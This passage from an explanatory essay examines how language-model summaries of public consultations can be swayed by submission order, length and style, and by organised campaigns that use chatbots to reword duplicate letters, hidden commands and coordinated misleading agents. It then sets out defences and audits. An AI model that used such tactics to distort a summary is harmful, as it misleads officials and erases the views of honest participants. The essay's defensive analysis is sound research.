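The improved submission counts as much as 2.3 ordinary ones in every row, but extra supporters matter less as the point becomes more common. So in this model, the form of a submission, like the order of submissions, matters most for rare points.

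Whether a point counts as rare depends on *p*. In a consultation with thousands of replies and a two-page summary, *p* might be only 0.02. A point made by 20 people would then appear 33% of the time. If one of them doubled their *p* to 0.04, this would rise only to 35%. If all 20 did, it would rise to 56%, about what it would be if another 20 people had made the point. An organised group can therefore gain a lot from advice on form that would hardly help one member acting alone.

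The model also shows why one person's influence is hard to measure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes removing a contribution and regenerating the passage to see whether it changes. Under the first set of assumptions, removing the only submission that makes a point lowers the point's chance of appearing by 20 percentage points. Removing one of 20 submissions that make the same point lowers it by only 0.3 points. The test would suggest that none of the 20 had any influence, even though together they are the reason the point appears.

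If a model labels each submission separately and a program counts the labels, as in Consult, a better-written submission still counts once. Its length and style can change the result only by changing its label, so the main way to gain influence is to send more submissions.

### When submissions do not act independently

The independence assumption is probably wrong. A model might leave out a whole topic in half of its runs and, in the other half, use each submission on that topic with probability 0.4. A single submission would still have a 20% chance overall. But a point made by 20 people would appear only 50% of the time, instead of the 99% expected under independence, because all 20 submissions would be left out together. If one unusually clear submission kept the model from leaving out the topic, it could raise that chance to nearly 100%, so form could matter a great deal even for a popular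 point.

Submissions can also reinforce each other. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question and the answers and reasons of five other AI agents, in random order, and asked it for a final answer. They told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer, and varied the number of misleading agents, the capability of the models behind them, and the length and style of their arguments.

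One set of questions used short stories that contained the correct answer. On the stories about race, GPT-4o was right 99% of the time with no misleading agents and 97.5% with two. Its accuracy fell to 79% with three and 52% with five. If each additional misleading agent had lowered accuracy only as much as each of the first two did, accuracy would still have been about 95% with five. The reasoning model o4-mini showed a similar pattern, with accuracy of 99% with two misleading agents, 88% with three and 72% with five.

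Each misleading agent replaced one that was trying to answer correctly, so three of them made a majority. Following a majority can be sensible on a factual question, and an aggregator is supposed to report what most people think. Still, if aggregators respond to numbers in this way, a group might gain little influence from extra members until it approaches a majority, and then gain a lot from each one. In the test of injected texts in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, evenly divided groups were also the easiest to tip.

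Ko and colleagues' data also allow a rough comparison between the effect of a longer submission and the effect of a second submitter. The table shows the accuracy of two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model when one misleading agent wrote one sentence, when one wrote three paragraphs, and when two wrote one sentence each.

| Deciding model and task | One agent, one sentence | One agent, three paragraphs | Two agents, one sentence each |
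|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, stories about gender | 81.4% | 71.9% | 65.1% |
| Larger model, stories about race | 91.4% | 81.2% | 73.4% |
| Smaller model, stories about gender | 77.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| Smaller model, stories about race | 85.8% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| Larger model, whether a task needs a tool | 56.0% | 53.5% | 40.9% |

With the larger model, having one misleading agent write three paragraphs did a little over half as much damage on the stories as adding a second misleading agent, and about a sixth as much on the tool task. With the smaller model, the two changes had similar effects. Ko and colleagues suggest that one long argument can be as disruptive as a larger group, but these figures support that only for the smaller model. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of length, because the second misleading agent also replaced an honest one.

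Length had almost no effect on the larger model for exam questions or for stories where the right answer was "unknown". Rhetorical style had a limited effect. When three misleading agents stressed their credentials, their logic or the emotions involved, the larger model's accuracy fell by up to seven percentage points on the "unknown" stories but did not fall on stories that contained the answer. Rhetoric did not make the smaller model easier to mislead.

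Better arguments misled the model more, even when they weren't much longer. The smaller Qwen model was 65% accurate on the gender stories when it wrote the three misleading arguments itself, and 54% accurate when the larger Qwen model wrote them. A campaign with a strong writing assistant might have a similar advantage over people who write without one. But all these models are old, and every question had a correct answer.

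### Strategic participants

Social choice theory gives a reason to expect some participants to be strategic. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Ratings have the same weakness. If two people give an AI system's answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, an honest rating from the third person makes the average 5, but a 0 lowers it to 4. In a written submission, someone with a mild objection could call the proposal a disaster, which changes what they appear to think as well as how they word it.

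People have less incentive to do this if they don't know what others think or which rule the organiser will use. But the paper cautions that organisers often can't guarantee that people won't know these things, and compares relying on their ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have studied people in a deliberation or an AI rule-setting exercise who knew that a model would summarise their texts, had a reason to get their point into the summary, and could choose how to write. The injection test in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* came close, but the researchers supplied the manipulative texts. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether models cast dishonest ballots, so it provides no evidence about how people write.

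No one appears to have published an estimate of *p* for a real consultation, or of the combined effect of order, length and style. An organiser could learn a lot by offering a random half of participants a small payment if the summary included their point, and comparing how the two halves wrote and how often the summary included their points.

### Organised groups and rewritten duplicates

Sending many submissions is an old tactic that requires no knowledge of language models. In one US rulemaking, a single submitter sent over seven million comments, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*. The Center separates three concerns about that case: identical or nearly identical comments, comments under other people's names, and automated filing. These call for different responses, because 200 copies of a letter show real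 support if 200 people signed them, but not if one person filed them all under invented names.

It can be hard to tell whether comments came from the people named on them. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) describes an air quality agency in Southern California that received 20,000 comments against a rule to encourage heat pumps. Of 172 people contacted about their comments, five replied, and three knew nothing about the comment in their name. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were false.

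Departments can use simple software to find and merge identical letters, but this is much harder if a language model rewrites each copy in different words. In the hypothetical model with *p* = 0.2, a campaign whose 20 copies are merged into one has a 20% chance of getting its point into the summary. If the 20 versions pass as separate submissions, the chance is 99%. Rewriting then has the same effect as adding 19 submissions, compared with 1.3 for the earlier improvement in form. In a system that counts labels, the campaign is counted as 20 supporters instead of one.

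In July 2026 the US congressional watchdog GAO reported that AI-generated comments were making it harder for the IRS, the US tax agency, to identify duplicates, and that the agency had no policy on mass comments or comments written with AI. One of the IRS's proposed rules, on digital assets, had drawn more than 44,000 comments, and officials were considering an AI tool to analyse comments, according to CFO Brew. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give every federal agency a year to set a policy on mass and computer-generated comments.

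AI-written comments are not yet common everywhere. In *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute ran the comments from two recent proceedings through a detection tool and found very few that AI had written. However, one proceeding had only 61 comments, and the result depends on how well the tool recognises AI text that a person has edited.

Rewritten copies would also undermine methods that treat agreement as a sign of reliability. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a system that scores each source before a model summarises them. The score is the rate at which two sources agree about the same claim, minus the rate at which they agree about unrelated claims, averaged over all the other sources. If half the claims are true and two honest sources are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of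 shared claims and 50% of unrelated ones, so their score is 0.18. Two copies always agree on shared claims, so their score is 0.50 even if their answers are unrelated to the truth.

By this rule, five coordinated copies would each outscore ten honest sources. Jiang and colleagues prove that honesty is rewarded only if sources are independent of each other given the truth, and an organised campaign violates that condition. The method is also meant for facts, and if applied to opinions, it would favour common views over rare ones.

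Organised groups can also exploit rules that protect minorities. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* scores a statement by the share of factions that feel represented in it, whatever their size. In one example with factions of five, four, two and two people, a statement that satisfies the two largest factions scores only 0.5, although those factions include nine of the 13 people. If a consultation used this score and found its factions by grouping similar replies, a small campaign that formed its own group would count as much as a far larger group.

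If participants talk to each other before submitting, a campaign can also influence what they think. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) recommends keeping the share of AI agents low in deliberations, where they can speed up agreement without changing its content. An outsider may be unable to tell a consensus that agents have shaped from one that people reached alone.

### When everyone optimises

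If a technique works, other people will copy it. Puerto and colleagues tested the effect of copying by having between one and ten of the documents in a prompt adopt the same technique. The best technique, adding a short summary at the top, moved a single product description up by 0.36 places. The average gain shrank as more documents adopted it and approached zero when all of them did.

If everyone adopts the tactic, the gain has to be about zero, because texts can't all move up the same list. For the same reason, those who don't adopt it lose more as others do, as in the earlier example of participants without a writing assistant. If nine of ten texts each gain 0.1 of a place, the remaining text loses 0.9 of a place.

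Everyone who makes the same point benefits when a summary includes it, so places in a summary are not quite like places in a list. But when there is room for only one of two different points, the other is left out.

The competition can also make the whole system worse off, as happened in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026). It studies websites whose AI agents keep rewriting short profiles so that a search system will select them, while the documents behind the profiles stay the same. The profiles hardly changed over the last 20 active days, so there was no sign that continued competition would repair the damage. One source of the difficulty, according to *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026), is that a platform has to guess whether a rewrite has improved a text or only made it better at influencing the model.

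If everyone writing to a department put their main point first, summaries would probably improve, and officials who read the originals would benefit too. But if they all added a statistic because this seemed to influence models, officials would have hundreds more figures to check, and a model that could not detect invented figures might report some as evidence.

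## Procedures that reduce the influence of form

An organiser can remove much of this influence by giving the model smaller tasks and leaving the counting to a program. Imbue's analysis and the UK's Consult already work partly this way. An invented consultation with eight replies shows what each step of a fuller procedure changes.

### Extracting and counting

Ana, Ben and Chloe are again writing about whether an AI system should answer medical questions. Dev opposes it in three pages, repeatedly raising dosage errors. Ewa writes, "my mum waits 3 weeks for a doctor, what else is she meant to do". Farid, Grace and Hugo each send a campaign's letter about wrong doses, but Hugo first asks a chatbot to reword his copy.

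The organiser first shuffles the replies. A program generates the order from a starting number, the *seed*, so anyone with the same list and seed can reproduce it. Submitting early or having a name near the start of the alphabet then gives no advantage. But an organiser who chooses the seed could try hundreds and keep the one that gives the result they prefer. The seed should therefore come from something the organiser can't control, such as a lottery draw after the deadline, and the organiser should fix the unshuffled list before the draw. Even after shuffling, some replies in a flat prompt will still be in the middle.

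For this reason, the model reads each reply in a separate prompt. Dev's three pages can't crowd out Ana's paragraph, and a command hidden in one reply can't directly change how the model reads another. Position still matters within a reply, because the model may miss a point in the middle of Dev's second page.

The model then fills in a form for each reply and copies a supporting quotation from the text:

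| Submitter | Position | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | For | Must cite sources |
| Ben | Against | Should refer people to a doctor |
| Chloe | For | Adults only |
| Dev | Against | Dosage errors |
| Ewa | Unclear | Long wait for a doctor |
| Farid, Grace, Hugo | Against | Wrong doses |

The form removes Dev's repetition without a word limit, and it has no field for a confident tone. But it favours people who write clearly. Ewa probably supports the idea but never says so, so she isn't counted. If the prompt let the model guess, it would count her, but it would also attribute opinions to people who don't hold them.

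Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built a system of this kind for 4,322 submissions to the European Commission on its planned Digital Fairness Act. They instructed the model not to infer anything and to give a word-for-word quotation for every topic. Of the 20,951 quotations, 99.1% matched the source text at least approximately. A matching quotation may still have the wrong topic label, and they have not yet evaluated the labels systematically. The system found no topic in about 3% of submissions. An organiser should have a person read those, because some may come from unclear writers like Ewa.

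The form of a submission can also matter before the model reads it. For attached documents, Bertaglia and colleagues use a filter that scores each paragraph higher for length and lower for digits, and the model does not read paragraphs with low scores. They found that the filter handles tables, itemised recommendations and short formulaic statements badly, so the model might never read a trade association's best statistics. Replies typed into the web form bypass the filter.

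Models extract positions much more consistently than reasons. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), four models classified 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. On a sample of 150, the models identified support or opposition correctly 92% to 97% of the time, whichever of five prompts they received. When they named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments. Choosing from a fixed list of 17 themes raised agreement to 30%, but accuracy still ranged from 41% to 70%. Some of the disagreement arose because the models could assign only one main argument to each comment, so letting them record several might work better. The choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt.

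The next step is to merge duplicates. "Dosage errors" and "wrong doses" are the same reason, and if they stay separate, a common concern looks like two rarer ones. Bertaglia and colleagues started with 1,458 labels outside their predefined topics, including "Payment Processor Censorship" and "Payment Processor Pressure", and merged them into 224. Merging too much would hide a rare concern inside a common one. For the campaign letter, the organiser can group the copies for display but count the people who sent them. Hugo then gains nothing by rewording his copy, though someone can still gain by filing under invented names.

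Ordinary code now counts five against, two for, one unclear, and four people worried about doses. Length and tone can't affect these totals, but extra submitters can, and a decisive legal objection raised by one person counts only once. The report therefore needs a separate list of rare reasons for officials to judge on their merits.

A model writes the report from this table, without the original replies. The organiser can define words such as "most" in advance and use the seed to order reasons with equal counts. A program should also draw the quotations at random from the replies that gave each reason, because a model that picked the best quotations would again favour polished writing.

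Finally, every claim links to the records and replies behind it. Readers can use these links to check what the report includes, but not to find what it omits, so the system should also let Ewa look up her own reply and see where the report used it.

### Making the model's output independent of order

Some researchers change the model itself so that order can't affect its output. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduces Set-Based Prompting, which changes the position encodings and the causal mask. The new encodings start every submission at the same position, such as 101 if the instructions take up 100 tokens, and the new mask prevents submissions from attending to each other. The text after the submissions can attend to all of them. Attention adds up their contributions, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the output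 is provably the same for every order.

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, show why their similar design needs a new mask as well as shared positions. Suppose one person writes that Paris is great and London is awful, and another writes the reverse. If their sentences have the same position numbers and every token can draw on every other, the model can't tell which adjective belongs to which city.

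The guarantee fails if the prompt numbers the submissions, because the numbers bring the order back. Rounding can also weaken it, since rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers, so Egressy and Stühmer run their models at higher precision. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says its version should remove order effects only in exact arithmetic.

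Accuracy can suffer because models were not trained on such inputs. On multiple-choice questions, Set-Based Prompting mostly scored within the range of the ordinary model's scores under different orders. When an answer was hidden in one of ten documents, McIlroy-Young and colleagues got better results by splitting the documents into a few groups than by treating all ten as unordered, but this gives up the full guarantee of order independence. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, improved accuracy by training the model on inputs in the new format.

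*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents PINE, a method that lets the model use the other texts when it processes each one. PINE calculates how relevant each of the other texts is to the one the model is processing and places the most relevant ones nearest to it, whatever their original order. It needs no training, but it took about twice as long as normal with two texts and eight times as long with 20. Wang and colleagues first summed relevance over all the tokens in a text, which turned the position bias into a length bias. They avoided this by averaging over the tokens instead.

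These methods require access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. They also don't correct for length or style. In Set-Based Prompting, for example, a long submission still contributes more tokens to the sum. The tests mostly involved choosing among a few options or finding an answer in up to 20 documents. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) reports almost perfectly stable rankings from small models, but the items ranked were films and books. Nobody seems to have tested such a method on summarizing hundreds of opinions.

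With a commercial model, an organiser can instead run several orders and combine the results, as in the swap test. Trying every order is impossible, because the number of possible orders for 400 submissions has 869 digits. *Found in the Middle* (2023) has the model rank several shuffles of the list, then picks the ranking that differs from the others on the fewest pairs. The improvement can be modest. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model chose among eight candidate database queries in two different orders and picked the same one 19% of the time. Combining several shuffles raised this to 23%, and a more elaborate scheme raised it to 33%. Written summaries can't be averaged, but an organiser could generate 20 and report how many mention each position.

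A strong model may need less correction. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer around in question-answering tests and found that models which reason at length were almost unaffected. Without such reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied between the best and worst positions by 2.2 points on average for questions about 20 documents, but by 20.8 points for multiple-choice questions in Chinese. These tests have one right answer, so they don't show whether the same models would weigh 400 opinions evenly.

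### Voting on statements that a model writes

*Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, introduces another approach, of the same name, which uses the model inside a voting procedure. The model answers two narrow kinds of query. For a *discriminative query*, it estimates how highly one person would rate a statement, given what that person wrote. For a *generative query*, it writes a new statement intended to be rated highly by a given group.

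Suppose a report must represent 400 people in five statements. The procedure uses the language model to find a statement that 80 people would rate as highly as possible, assigns it to the 80 people with the highest predicted ratings, and sets those people aside. It repeats this with the remaining people until everyone has a statement. If the model's answers are perfect at both steps, the result satisfies *balanced justified representation*, which means that no group of 80 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level but all rate their assigned statements below it. A majority therefore can't determine all five statements if 80 people share a different view.

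The generative query uses a flat prompt again, so the order and length of submissions affect its output. Fish and colleagues show why this is hard to avoid. They prove that if a generative query can cover at most 64 of the 400 people, no procedure can guarantee representation in every case, however many queries it makes. But sampling can work if people's preferences have enough structure.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, allows for wrong answers from the language model and for statements of different lengths. In its system, PROSE, which uses GPT-4o, the organiser limits the total length of the statements, and each statement needs supporters in proportion to its length. With 400 people and a limit of 600 words, a 60-word statement needs 40 supporters. PROSE starts by requiring a high predicted rating and adds a statement if enough of the remaining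 people reach that rating. It then removes those people. When no statement qualifies, it tries shorter ones and then lowers the required rating.

The guarantee weakens gradually as the answers get worse. Let β be the largest error in any predicted rating. A generated statement may fall short of the best possible one in three ways: its supporters may rate it up to δ lower, it may have only a share γ of the support, and the model may search only among statements up to a share μ of the allowed length. For a missing statement of *c* words, with *n* people and *B* words in total, the theorem for the full procedure rules out any neglected group with

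$$\text{size} \ge \frac{1}{\gamma\mu}\left\lceil\frac{cn}{B}\right\rceil \quad\text{and}\quad \text{rating gap} > 2\beta+\delta$$

The gap is the difference between a rating that everyone in the group would give the missing statement and the ratings they give their assigned ones. If β and δ are 1 and γ and μ are 0.85, a group needs 56 people instead of 40, and the gap must exceed 3. On a six-point scale, the guarantee then covers people who would rate the missing statement 6 and their assigned one 1 or 2. If β is 2, the gap must exceed 5, which is impossible on that scale, so the guarantee never applies. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure with such queries can improve on 2β + δ, though results in simulations were much better than the worst case.

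The theorem still holds when a submitter causes errors deliberately, as long as the errors stay within these limits. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' scheme for scoring sources, the proof doesn't assume that errors are random or independent. But the limits apply to every person and every query. If one submitter tricks the model into predicting a 6 where the true rating is 1, β becomes 5 and the theorem no longer guarantees anything for anyone. The logic of the proof suggests that, with a few such submitters, other groups would need only a few more members to keep their guarantee, but Boehmer and colleagues don't prove this.

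A command in a generative query is potentially worse, because it could produce a statement that hardly anyone supports and push γ towards zero. PROSE helps defend against this by generating several candidates from different groups and adding the one with the most predicted supporters. A statement produced by the command would lose if an unaffected group had produced one with more predicted supporters. To prevent that, the submitter would also have to distort the model's predictions for many other people, which are based on those people's own texts.

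Nobody knows the size of β in practice. Boehmer and colleagues checked the predictions for 51 people who had voted on other residents' comments in Bowling Green, Kentucky. For 84% of them, the average predicted rating was higher for comments they had voted for than for those they had voted against. The theorem depends on the largest error, which these averages don't show.

The length of a submission can also affect PROSE's predictions. GPT-4o tended to overrate short, generic statements, so PROSE subtracts up to one point when a statement leaves out details from a person's text. Suppose Ana and Dev both agree with a statement at level 5, and it covers everything in Ana's short reply but few of the details in Dev's longer one. Ana's score stays at 5, while Dev's might fall to 4.2, so PROSE would count Ana as a supporter earlier than Dev.

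In tests on three sets of 80 drug reviews and one set of comments from 41 Bowling Green residents, PROSE's statements had average ratings of 3.4 to 3.9 out of 6, compared with 2.8 to 3.1 for statements from a single prompt containing all the texts. However, GPT-4o both wrote the statements and rated them, using a different prompt for the ratings. For an obesity drug, statements it wrote without seeing any reviews scored 3.15, only slightly below PROSE's 3.39, so statements may score well partly by being plausible generalities.

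### Rewriting every submission in one style

An organiser could also have a model rewrite every submission in neutral language before the aggregator reads it. Ewa's reply might become "The respondent supports AI medical advice because of long waits for doctors." This version would be at less of a disadvantage beside a lawyer's letter, but it leaves out her frustration and gives a definite answer to a question she left open.

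Defenders of rewriting can reply that a short report loses most people's voices anyway, and that officials can still read the originals. The organiser could also use the neutral copies only for comparisons and record strength of feeling in a separate field. This answer is reasonable when a judge has to score submissions, but weaker for a summary, because the rewriting model has to interpret each text first and, like writing assistants, can shift opinions in the process. Bertaglia and colleagues instead allow no paraphrase at any stage.

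A system that already extracts positions and reasons probably gains little from also rewriting the submissions. If it extracts the same positions and reasons from the original and the rewritten version, the rewrite was unnecessary. If they differ, someone has to read the original to find out which extraction is right.

### Asking participants

Participants can judge better than any model whether a summary represents them. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, Fish and colleagues produced five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents. They then assigned one statement to each of 100 other people, 75 of whom said that it captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 "mostly". This is good evidence that the statements covered common views. But the raters had not written the original texts, so the trial can't show whether the model neglected a participant who wrote badly.

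To find out whether some groups feel less well represented than others, an organiser has to ask the original submitters and compare groups, such as early and late filers or people who wrote long and short replies. Small differences will be hard to detect. If 160 of 400 people answer and about 80% feel represented, chance alone typically shifts the gap between two halves of the respondents by six percentage points. Some people will also say they don't feel represented because they dislike the majority's view, so the organiser should ask whether the report includes their point.

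Asking people before the count does more to correct mistakes. The organiser can send each person their completed form, and Ewa can change "unclear" to "for". This would also help meet the standard in Noveck's essay in Reboot Democracy that people should be able to contest how a summary represents them. A correction affects only the submitter's own record, so it gives a manipulator little new power. But people who struggle to write a clear reply may also be less likely to answer a follow-up email.

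### An audit that an organiser could run

An organiser can apply the invariance test to its own system. Before seeing any results, it should fix the model, the prompts, the edits and the measure of change. It then makes one kind of edit at a time:

| Edit | What stays the same | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder all submissions | Every word | Which positions appear, and whose |
| Paraphrase some, in plainer and more polished versions | Positions, reasons, facts and degree of certainty | Changes in labels, scores and quotations |
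| Lengthen some with repetition | Positions, reasons and facts | The same, and who gains |
| Shorten some by cutting repetition | Positions, reasons and facts | The same, and who loses |

Two people should check the edited texts, because a model that paraphrases "might help" as "will help" would spoil the test.

The audit takes little compute when each submission has its own prompt. For the lengthening test, the model reads all 400 originals and their padded versions twice, which takes 1,600 short calls. Suppose 3% of labels differ between the two readings of the originals, 5% between the two readings of the padded versions, and 8% between an original and its padded version. The average noise is 4%, so padding accounts for the other four percentage points. The organiser should also report whether the labels change mostly in one direction.

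Auditing a flat summary takes many more runs. Suppose a rare point appears in 40% of summaries when it comes first and 20% when it comes in the middle. With 20 runs for each position, chance typically moves the difference by 14 points, so the audit could easily miss the effect. With 100 runs each, chance moves it by only about six points.

For systems that rank or select submissions, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) offers a simple measure of position bias, the rate at which the model selects from each place in the prompt. If a model quotes 20 of 400 submissions, and the organiser shuffles them before every run, it should quote from each place 5% of the time. A higher rate for the first places would show primacy, a bias towards early submissions.

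The organiser should repeat the audit with a second model, because the themes in the study by Najera and colleagues depended heavily on the choice of model. It should publish the seed, the prompts, the number of runs and all the results, including those of runs it did not use for the report. It should release these details with the final report, because releasing them before the deadline would show submitters which kind of padding works. Before running the audit, the organiser should commit to publishing it, because readers will learn little from audits that appear only when the results are good.
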